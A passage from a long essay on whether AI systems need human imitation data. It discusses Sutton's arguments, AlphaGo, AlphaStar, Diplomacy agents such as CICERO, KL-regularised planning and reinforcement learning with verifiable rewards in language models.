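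The example is harder than most real problems, which have many acceptable answers. But even if 10²⁰ answers were acceptable, the chance of guessing one would be only about 10⁻⁷⁴. Feedback after each token would help much more. If the model found out whether each token was correct before moving to the next, it would need about 50,000 tries per token on average, or a million for the whole answer. The difficulty therefore depends more on how long the learner waits for useful feedback than on the length of the task.

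Sutton's solution to delayed rewards is temporal-difference learning, which he invented. The learner keeps predicting the final outcome and treats any rise in that prediction as a reward. In chess, capturing a piece makes a win look more likely, so the learner can reinforce the capture without waiting for the end of the game. Sutton thinks the same process could guide an agent through something like founding a company, where the reward may take ten years to arrive. The method is good at assigning credit to the steps that led to outcomes the learner has seen. It helps less before the first success, when the learner has no basis for predicting one. Researchers have also built agents that seek novelty, which helps them try more things, but there are far too many 20-token strings for novelty alone to find the right one.

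Imitation also provides much more information per example. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was, and much less if failure was nearly certain. Seeing the correct token out of 50,000 provides up to log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The usual figure is lower because real text is fairly predictable, but a worked answer still gives a learner a lot of information that a failing result does not.

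### The argument for learning from experience

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Much the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton argues that adding human knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but progress then levels off. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

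Only some of the examples in this essay support the argument against imitation that people sometimes draw from it. The successful speech and vision systems did not use the researchers' theories, but they needed a great deal of human data in the form of recordings and photographs, usually labeled by people. Language models are similar. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they used enormous amounts of computing power but will eventually run into the limits of the internet.

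In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they think it is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields on its own, because new theorems and technologies are not in the existing data. They want agents that learn over months or years and whose rewards come from the measured consequences of their actions. A health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and an agent that designs materials might learn from how strong those materials are. If a human expert instead scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn that the plan was better than the expert thought. Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and that getting past such ideas required contact with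 the world.

This is a good argument that going beyond human knowledge requires experience, but a much weaker one that machines can do without human examples, as Silver and Sutton's own evidence shows. One of their main cases is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton even say that a small amount of human data may support a large amount of autonomous learning, which fits the training version of the hypothesis well. The competence they credit to imitation is also much of what HLMI requires.

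### Is human text a bad place to start?

Sutton took a stronger position in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether imitation could provide a useful prior, a set of reasonable first attempts that a model could then improve through experience. Sutton said no, arguing that a prior has to be an initial belief that can turn out to be true or false, and that a model without a goal has no such beliefs.

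This objection applies to a model that has only been through pretraining. Once developers reward the model for correct proofs, there is a right answer, and the reward can correct the model's initial guesses. Patel made this point using models that had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it mostly involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves by acting in it. His reply is compatible with imitation being a useful start in mathematics. The remaining disagreement is about whether imitation is also a useful start for tasks with messier feedback.

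Sutton also argued from history that starting with human knowledge had always been harmful in practice, though he agreed that it need not be in principle. He speculated that this was because researchers become attached to that approach. If he is right, laboratories may stay with language models for too long, but it doesn't follow that a system that starts from human text can't reach HLMI.

Patel's reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), argues that human data can be a necessary stage even if later systems do without it. He borrowed Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but a society with water wheels could not have gone straight to solar panels. Patel thinks nobody could have trained a model from scratch by RL to win Olympiad gold or write whole applications, because the model would have had no reasonable attempts to build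 on.

The arithmetic of exploration supports him, although no one has run a fair test that gives a system without human data the same money and computing power. Patel goes too far when he describes imitation as RL with episodes one token long. Imitation can solve the exploration problem because the imitator sees what the expert chose, whereas an RL agent finds out only how good its own choice was.

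Patel expects methods that start from nothing to win eventually. He thinks that if language models reach AGI first, the systems they build next will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. He and Sutton may therefore disagree more about the first HLMI than about what comes after it.

Sutton's position also sounds softer in his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, where he says that prior knowledge can help and should not conflict with learning. Javed says that any amount of pretraining is fine if the system keeps learning afterwards. But he doubts that their methods would work on an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. Their views are still far from current practice, but the main disagreement is now about when learning stops.

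### Do children learn by imitation?

In the September interview, Patel said that children copy sounds and words, and later more complicated skills. Sutton answered that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and that imitation is not a basic learning process in animals. Speaking to Sequoia Capital, he added that a child may hear that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move to say "Paris", so the child has to find that out by trying.

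Sutton has a point if "imitation" is meant in the strict sense used in machine learning, because behaviour cloning needs a record of the expert's actions, and a child learning to speak hears only the sound those actions produce. But that sound is a target that came from another person, and without it the child would have no reason to say "Paris" rather than some other word. Learning to speak seems to combine imitating a sound with trial and error over how to produce it.

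Patel's best example, from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, was seal hunting, which people in the Arctic partly depend on to survive. It takes a long series of steps that no individual could work out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel's mind would be most of the way to understanding a human one.

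Patel and Sutton seem to have had different kinds of intelligence in mind. One contributor to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* noted that Patel was thinking of science and engineering, while Sutton was thinking of infants. Patel's examples matter more for HLMI, because nearly all paid intellectual work depends on knowledge that earlier generations passed on. Even if Sutton is right about how animal minds develop, that doesn't show that a machine could learn accountancy from scratch at a reasonable cost.

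### Evolution and AI-generating algorithms

The best argument that human examples are not necessary is that human intelligence evolved without any. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed that researchers try to automate a similar process with what he called AI-generating algorithms. Such an algorithm would search for better network designs and learning rules, and generate the environments in which its agents train. People would design this algorithm, and it would discover the rest of the system.

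Generating environments could also solve the exploration problem. If a task is so hard that an agent never succeeds, the algorithm can create an easier one, then gradually harder ones. Clune and his collaborators tried a version of this with POET, a program that invents obstacle courses for simulated walking robots while training robots to cross them. Some of its robots learned to cross courses that robots trained directly on those courses from scratch could not. But crossing a simulated obstacle course is very different from doing office work, and the algorithm needs a way to select tasks worth learning from endless possibilities.

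Evolution is therefore evidence against the strong form of the necessity claim, but it counts much less against the weak form, which is about speed. It took billions of years and an entire planet, and nobody knows how much of that a well-designed algorithm could skip.

### A company trying to do without human data

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now testing the idea with substantial resources. The Decoder reports that he registered it in November 2025 and wants it to build a system that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia Capital describes the approach as RL with no pretraining and no human data. This is a statement of intent, and Sequoia, as an investor, has an interest in the outcome. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the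 company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Kahn reports that by September it had added six more people it calls co-founders, including former DeepMind staff.

The company will face a difficulty that AlphaGo Zero did not, because English, contract law and accounting rules are human conventions, whereas good moves in Go are good whether or not people know about them. A program can't discover what "invoice" means by playing against itself. Agents that learned the negotiation game Diplomacy purely by self-play had a related problem with human conventions. A machine that does human jobs must therefore learn from people at some point.

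A machine could still learn from people without imitating them. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. An agent might similarly learn language from how people respond to what it does. But people respond slowly, and each response takes someone's time, whereas the text they have already written is available at once. If the agent read that text and learned to predict it, it would be doing something like pretraining.

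If a system learned ordinary office work without pretraining, at a cost similar to that of a language model, that would be strong evidence against the weak necessity claim, even if the system was still well short of HLMI. Another record in a game with exact rules would be much less important, because it would add little to what AlphaGo Zero has already shown.

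## How do imitation and algorithmic methods work together?

Many systems that combine imitation with algorithmic methods first train a network to imitate people, then use an algorithm to change the network's choices, with some penalty for moving too far from what people would do. Engineers can write this penalty into the training or planning objective, or it can be a side effect of how a search allocates its time.

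### A formula for the trade-off

Suppose a network has learned from human records and gives each action a the probability τ(a) in some situation. Search or RL has also produced an estimate Q(a) of how well each action will turn out. We want a new policy π that earns a high value but stays close to τ. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

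which is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on actions that people rarely take. The goal is to choose the π that makes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · D(π‖τ)

as large as possible, where λ is a positive number that sets the price of departing from human behavior.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise this total. The gain from adding probability must therefore be the same for every action that the policy uses. For action a, that gain is

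Q(a) − λ log(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ

Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(b) · exp(Q(b) / λ) over all actions b and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the new policy is the human policy multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with value. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built a planning method called piKL on this objective, and developers use the same formula when they train language models by RL.

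Suppose people choose move A 70% of the time, move B 25% and move C 5%, and the moves have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

| λ | A | B | C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Close to 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A very large λ gives pure imitation, and a λ close to 0 gives pure optimisation. In between, a move that people seldom make can be more likely than a common one, but only if it is good enough. C becomes as likely as A when λ is about 0.27.

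An action with τ = 0 keeps a probability of 0 however valuable it is. Neural networks seldom give a probability of exactly 0, but a tiny one has much the same effect. An action that people take once in a million times must be worth about 13.8λ more than one they almost always take to become equally likely. If λ is 0.1 and values run from 0 to 1, no action can be that much better. Imitation can therefore keep the algorithm from finding the best action, and Sutton and others raise this objection to starting from human data.

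The penalty is useful, however, when the value estimates are wrong. Suppose C is really worth 0.1, not the estimated 0.9. The policy with λ = 0.1 would then earn an average of 0.13, less than half the 0.27 that pure imitation would earn. With λ = 1, it would earn 0.28. How closely a system should follow people depends on how much its designers can trust its value estimates.

### Human habits inside a search

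Tree search can combine the ingredients without an explicit penalty. AlphaGo Zero chooses which line to examine next using a version of a rule called PUCT, which works equally well with a prior learned from people. Each move's score is its average value Q plus an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and smaller for moves the search has already tried often. If the values in the example above stayed fixed and c, the weight on exploration, were 1, the first 100 simulations would try A about 9 times, B about 5 and C about 86. After 10,000 simulations, about 98% would have gone to C. The human prior's influence fades as the search continues, so it matters most when computing time is short.

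The search tends to even out the moves' scores, because each visit to the leading move lowers its bonus. If all the scores equal a constant K, each move's share of visits is roughly proportional to τ(a) / (K − Q(a)). This is also a human policy multiplied by a factor that grows with value, though not exponentially. Jacob and colleagues cite a proof that these shares approximately maximise value minus a KL penalty, with the two policies in the divergence swapped. For a given number of simulations, a larger c keeps the search closer to human play.

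Jacob and colleagues tested whether such a search could make a network both a better imitator and a stronger player. They started with Maia, a family of chess networks that each imitate players of a certain rating. The strongest Maia imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays hundreds of points below them. Without search, it predicted 53.2% of their moves. With 50 simulations per move, it predicted 54.3% when c was 2, but only 52.4% when c was 0.5, because its choices moved too far from human play. In Go, search raised a network's accuracy at predicting professionals' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the versions with search also won more than 85% of their games against the same networks without it.

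This is probably because good players look ahead. A network that picks a move in a single pass has to predict the results of their planning, while a short search can reproduce some of it. In chess, adding search improved accuracy by only 0.2 points for players rated around 1100 but by 1.1 points for those around 1900. This suggests that pure imitation captures skilled people's deliberate reasoning less well than their habits. That matters for HLMI because much professional work involves such reasoning.

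### A network that copies its own search

AlphaGo Zero was trained by expert iteration, a method in which a network learns to imitate a search that it guided, then guides the next one. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the search as a slow expert and the network as its fast apprentice. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search finds strong moves in one position but learns nothing that applies to others, while a network can carry knowledge over between positions. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but the loop can also start with a network that has learned from human examples and then learns from search.

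The method can also get around compounding errors. DAgger needs an expert to label every situation the learner gets into, and few human experts would have the time. A search can label as many positions as the available computing power allows, including ones that no competent person would have reached. This works only where the program can simulate the consequences of an action and distinguish good results from bad.

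### What AlphaGo took from people

The original AlphaGo combined human games, self-play and search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the researchers built it in stages.

AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to copy human moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. The network predicted 57.0% of the moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. They then improved a copy of the network through reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a leading Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

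The next stage was a value network that estimates who will win from a given position. Human games were poor training data for it. All the positions in one game share the same result, so the network learned to recognise games instead of evaluating positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then had the RL network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. This brought the error on new games down to 0.234, almost the same as the 0.226 on training games.

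Finally, Silver and colleagues put the networks into a tree search that used the PUCT rule. AlphaGo played better when the prior came from the human-trained network than when it came from the RL network, even though the RL network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. For judging positions, however, a value network based on the RL network's games worked better than one based on the human-trained network's games.

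The PUCT rule makes this explanation plausible. If a network puts 99% of its probability on one move, the others get very small bonuses, and the search is slow to explore them even if one is better. Such confidence is fine for choosing moves directly if it's usually right, but a network that guides a search has to leave enough probability for the alternatives. In AlphaGo, human data helped most with choosing which moves to consider, and self-play helped most with evaluating the resulting positions.

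The combination won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. In that match, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Kasparov. AlphaGo Zero later did better without human games, but it trained its prior to match the share of visits its search gave each move, which can keep the prior spread over several moves. The advantage of the human prior may therefore have depended on the kind of RL that AlphaGo used.

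### How much human data helped in StarCraft

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and command an army in real time. They see only part of the map, make thousands of decisions in a game of about ten minutes, and choose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. DeepMind (2019) announced that its program AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

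Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why they did not start from random play. Suppose a program has learned to fight reasonably well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so RL will make it less likely to try again. To discover that aircraft can work, it would have to stumble on a long, precise series of actions that builds them and uses them well.

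AlphaStar began by imitating players in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of human players. It then improved through reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. In some games it also earned extra reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings.

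The researchers measured what each use of human data contributed in a simplified version of the training, limited to one map and one matchup among the game's three races.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty throughout | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

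On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent, "very easy", has 418. RL without human data therefore produced a player worse than that opponent.

Reinforcement learning (RL) that started from human play added only 84 rating points when the policy was free to drift away from that play. Penalizing the drift added another 380. This suggests that without the penalty, RL lost useful human strategies before learning how to improve them.

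These results support the weak form of the necessity claim in StarCraft, at least with the methods and computing power of 2019. They don't show that human games were indispensable, because each run was limited to 10¹⁰ steps and a different method of exploration might have done better. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex video game, learned by self-play without human games and beat a professional team. However, its designers added human knowledge in another way, through carefully chosen intermediate rewards, and the match used somewhat simplified rules.

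### Why self-play fails when players must cooperate

A program that learns from human games of StarCraft avoids a very long search. In games that require cooperation, a program can learn things from human games that it would never learn from self-play, however long it trained.

The board game Diplomacy is the best-studied example. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and players usually need such help to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves.

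Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They began with a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, and tested DORA in 26 games against some of that version's best human players. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck, so it learned to play well without human data, despite the enormous number of possible orders.

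DORA did much worse in the seven-player game, where an average player scores one seventh, or about 14.3%. A single DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, but a single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. Each program did badly when the other six players shared habits different from its own. The researchers then trained DORA again from a different random start, and each version scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other.

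Suppose, for example, that two allies can attack from the north or the south, and the attack succeeds only if both choose the same side. The rules favor neither side. If self-play happens to settle on the south, the program will always succeed with a copy of itself, but only 10% of the time with people who choose the north 90% of the time. With ten such conventions, each settled at random, the chance of matching people on all of them is 1 in 1,024. More self-play would only make the program better at following its own conventions.

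Go doesn't have this problem because it's a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of that kind, there is a policy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent, including one with unusual habits, and suitable self-play methods converge towards it. Self-play has also reached superhuman strength at six-player poker, where cooperation matters little, so the number of players isn't decisive.

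This argument for human data is stronger than the one about how much computation exploration takes, because it would hold even with unlimited computing power. It applies to much of the work HLMI would have to do, such as managing a team or negotiating a contract. But it shows only that a machine needs to learn from people, which it might do without imitating them. Researchers have tried to design programs that cooperate with people without any human data, but the programs have worked only in simplified settings.

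### Keeping a planner close to human play

Jacob and colleagues applied piKL to Diplomacy with a program that plans one turn ahead and is penalized for departing from a policy trained on human games. Because all players move at once, the value of an order depends on what the others do. The program therefore chooses provisional policies for all seven players, updates the value of each action, and repeats until the policies approach an equilibrium. Before planning, it narrows each player's options to at most 30 likely actions, which usually excludes actions that people would almost never take.

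The program was penalized for departing from human behavior, with λ setting the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than planners with no penalty and was also about 6% better at predicting people. A small penalty therefore made the program stronger in this game. An agent that ignores how its allies are likely to behave will make plans that they don't carry out.

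piKL used the human policy only when planning a move. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, brought it into self-play as well and called the resulting program Diplodocus. They also separated two uses of λ that piKL had treated as one. A cautious beginner may follow habit closely while an expert calculates more, so the program assumes that the players have a range of λ values. It then chooses its own move with a very low λ. Diplodocus can therefore expect human behavior from others without limiting itself to what people usually do.

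The researchers tested it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. Four programs played 50 games each. One of them, BRBot, had learned to play as well as it could against opponents that only imitated people. The two versions of Diplodocus differed in how closely the players in their training games followed human habits. The ranking below covers the 43 participants, including programs, who played at least five games.

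| Player | Use of human data | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stays close to human play during self-play | 1 | 27% |
| Best-ranked human | – | 2 | 25% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker tie for some players | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | Trains against human imitators | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | None during training | 32 | 13% |

The margins of error are wide, about four percentage points for Diplodocus and six for the best-ranked human, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The company that ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large, and other evidence supports it. Three expert players judged the programs' moves without knowing which program made them, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would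 most like to cooperate with.

A separate test against a mixed pool of programs helps to show where the improvement came from. DORA scored 13%, a version that started from human play but then trained freely scored 15%, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. As in StarCraft, starting from human data helped a little, and staying close to it throughout training helped much more. In StarCraft the penalty was mainly meant to keep varied strategies available, but in Diplomacy it also keeps the program's conventions compatible with those of its human partners.

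*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same approach to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It keeps the original human-trained policy as a fixed reference. If the reference changed along with the program, each round of training could move the program a little further from human conventions.

### Adding language

In the full game of Diplomacy, players spend most of their time negotiating in private. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes CICERO, a program that a team at Meta built to play the full game. CICERO needs human data even more than Diplodocus does, because self-play alone does not teach a program English. In earlier experiments, agents that learned to communicate by self-play completed their tasks in a language that people could not understand.

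CICERO's dialogue comes from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained first on internet text and then on messages from about 40,000 human games. A model that only imitated these messages would sound like a Diplomacy player, but it might promise support for an attack that made no sense. CICERO therefore has a separate planner, which predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversation so far. The planner uses a policy and value estimates learned through self-play that penalized departures from human behavior, much as in Diplodocus.

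The planner passes its choices to the language model as an "intent", a set of moves for CICERO and for the player it is addressing. To train the model to use intents, the researchers used another model to infer which moves each message in the human games implied, and added those moves to the training data. If the intent is for CICERO to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model might write a message asking Italy for support there. Other programs then filter out messages that are nonsensical, don't match the plan or would reveal too much. CICERO updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

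To measure how much the intents helped, the researchers asked experts to rate unfiltered messages in 126 situations. With a plain language model, 76% of the messages were consistent with the planned moves and 21% were of high quality. These figures rose to 83% and 29% when the model also received the state of the board, and to 93% and 37% when the intents were added. The planner therefore improved the program's messages as well as its moves, although most messages were still not of high quality.

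Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. This is strong play, but it is not evidence that CICERO was better than the best human players.

CICERO is unusual in fitting both the training and architecture versions of the hypothesis. It learned by imitation and RL, and during play an explicit planner works out the consequences of moves. Its designers could build that planner because Diplomacy's exact rules let a simulator calculate where every unit will end up after a set of orders. A program negotiating a business deal would have to learn to predict what would happen if each side kept its promises.

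## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out what imitation taught?

Like AlphaStar, the leading language models learn first by imitation and then by RL. RL makes them much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them new abilities or only makes them more reliable at things they had already picked up from human text.

### Learning from checked answers

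The usual method is RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check. Without being shown a worked solution, the model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning and then an answer. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

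A popular version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If an attempt earns reward r, its score is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts on that problem. The training step is the same as in the simple chess program, with A in place of R, and usually includes a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are right. Each correct attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it scores 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

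### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Before RL, developers usually train a pretrained model on worked solutions, many of them written by people. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers thought human solutions might limit what the model tried, partly because people often leave out the reflection and checking that led to an answer. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

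With one try per problem, the model solved 15.6% of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, before RL and 77.9% after. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0% for the second figure.) Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. During training, the model's responses grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

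The "Zero" in the name refers only to the missing worked solutions. DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and code, and DeepSeek's researchers say this training enabled it to produce plausible attempts for RL to select from. People also wrote many of the training problems. The mathematics set had about 26,000 questions from exams and competitions, each with a reference answer.

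Some web pages in the pretraining data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned some of its reasoning from them. To test whether RL works without such help, the researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After RL it scored 22.3% on the same AIME, compared with 7.9% for an ordinary instruction-following version. RL can therefore greatly improve a base model that has not seen another reasoning model's output.

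DeepSeek later added some imitation back in. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers trained the next version on a few thousand examples rewritten in a more conversational style. That version scored 71.7% on following instructions, up from R1-Zero's 46.6%, but its AIME score fell from 77.9% to 59.0%, which the researchers attribute to the small number of examples. After further rounds of RL and imitation, the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 83.3% on following instructions and 79.8% on AIME.

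### One try or 256

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on single tries doesn't show whether the model can now solve problems that used to be beyond it. To study this, researchers give a model k tries at each problem and count the problem as solved if any of them succeeds. If the model solves a problem with probability p per try and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

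Suppose a test has two problems.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 per try | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Chance of solving problem 2 per try | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| Average pass@256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

After RL, the model is 20 times as likely to be right on a single try, but it can no longer solve problem 2. The base model overtakes it at 48 tries. A loss like this could easily happen in training. With eight attempts at problem 2, the base model has a 92% chance of failing every time, so there will seldom be a success to reinforce, and training on other problems may make the rare correct solution even less likely.

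### The crossover in real models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared several open models before and after RLVR, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, on programming, and on problems that include images. In mathematics, k went up to 128 on some sets and 1,024 on others.

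The RL-trained models solved more problems with one try each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them, usually somewhere between tens and hundreds of tries. On a mathematics set called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps a model find correct solutions more efficiently but does not give it fundamentally new ways to reason.

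They also followed one model through training. These are its scores on competition problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Three of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried left pass@256 on these problems at or just above the base model's level. So RLVR does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but none of the six algorithms expanded it by much.

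Yue and colleagues suggest that the prior from pretraining, which makes the first successes possible, also limits what RL can find. The model samples its attempts from that prior, and an attempt that departs far from it is usually nonsense and gets no reward. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem because it had far fewer possible actions and started without a human prior. In StarCraft, a penalty for drifting from human play helped preserve useful variety. But when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty of this kind, pass@128 was much lower than without it.

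Imitating a stronger model added abilities that RL on the small model had not. DeepSeek had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text written by DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation, and Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model beat its base model at every k they tested. But R1 had developed much of its reasoning through RL, so the distilled model was partly learning the results of RL on a much larger model.

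### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Language models don't guess at random, but a high pass@1024 could still include many correct answers that the model reached through bad reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and correct reasoning. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of the same model, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the RL-trained model did better at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 1,024.

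They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that such an attempt gets the right answer, and β the same chance for an attempt with faulty reasoning. With many attempts per problem, the average GRPO scores are

(1 − c)(α − β) / σ for correct reasoning

−c(α − β) / σ for faulty reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If c = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about 1.46 and −0.36, so training favors correct reasoning even though the verifier never looks at it. If faulty reasoning reached the right answer just as often, α − β would be 0 and the effect would disappear. Multiple-choice questions come closer to that than long calculations do.

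Lucky guesses probably explain some of the crossover, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues had checked the reasoning by hand on the AIME problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems where they could tell, and the RL-trained model to four of six. They also found the crossover in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard. The programming evidence is mixed, though, because Wen and colleagues cite another team whose RL-trained model kept its lead on a programming benchmark.

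RLVR also doesn't always produce reasoning that people can rely on. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether an outsider can check the steps a model writes and whether its answer depends on them. RLVR tended to improve both on some tasks, such as advanced geometry, but rewarding the answer does not guarantee either.

### Gains hidden by losses

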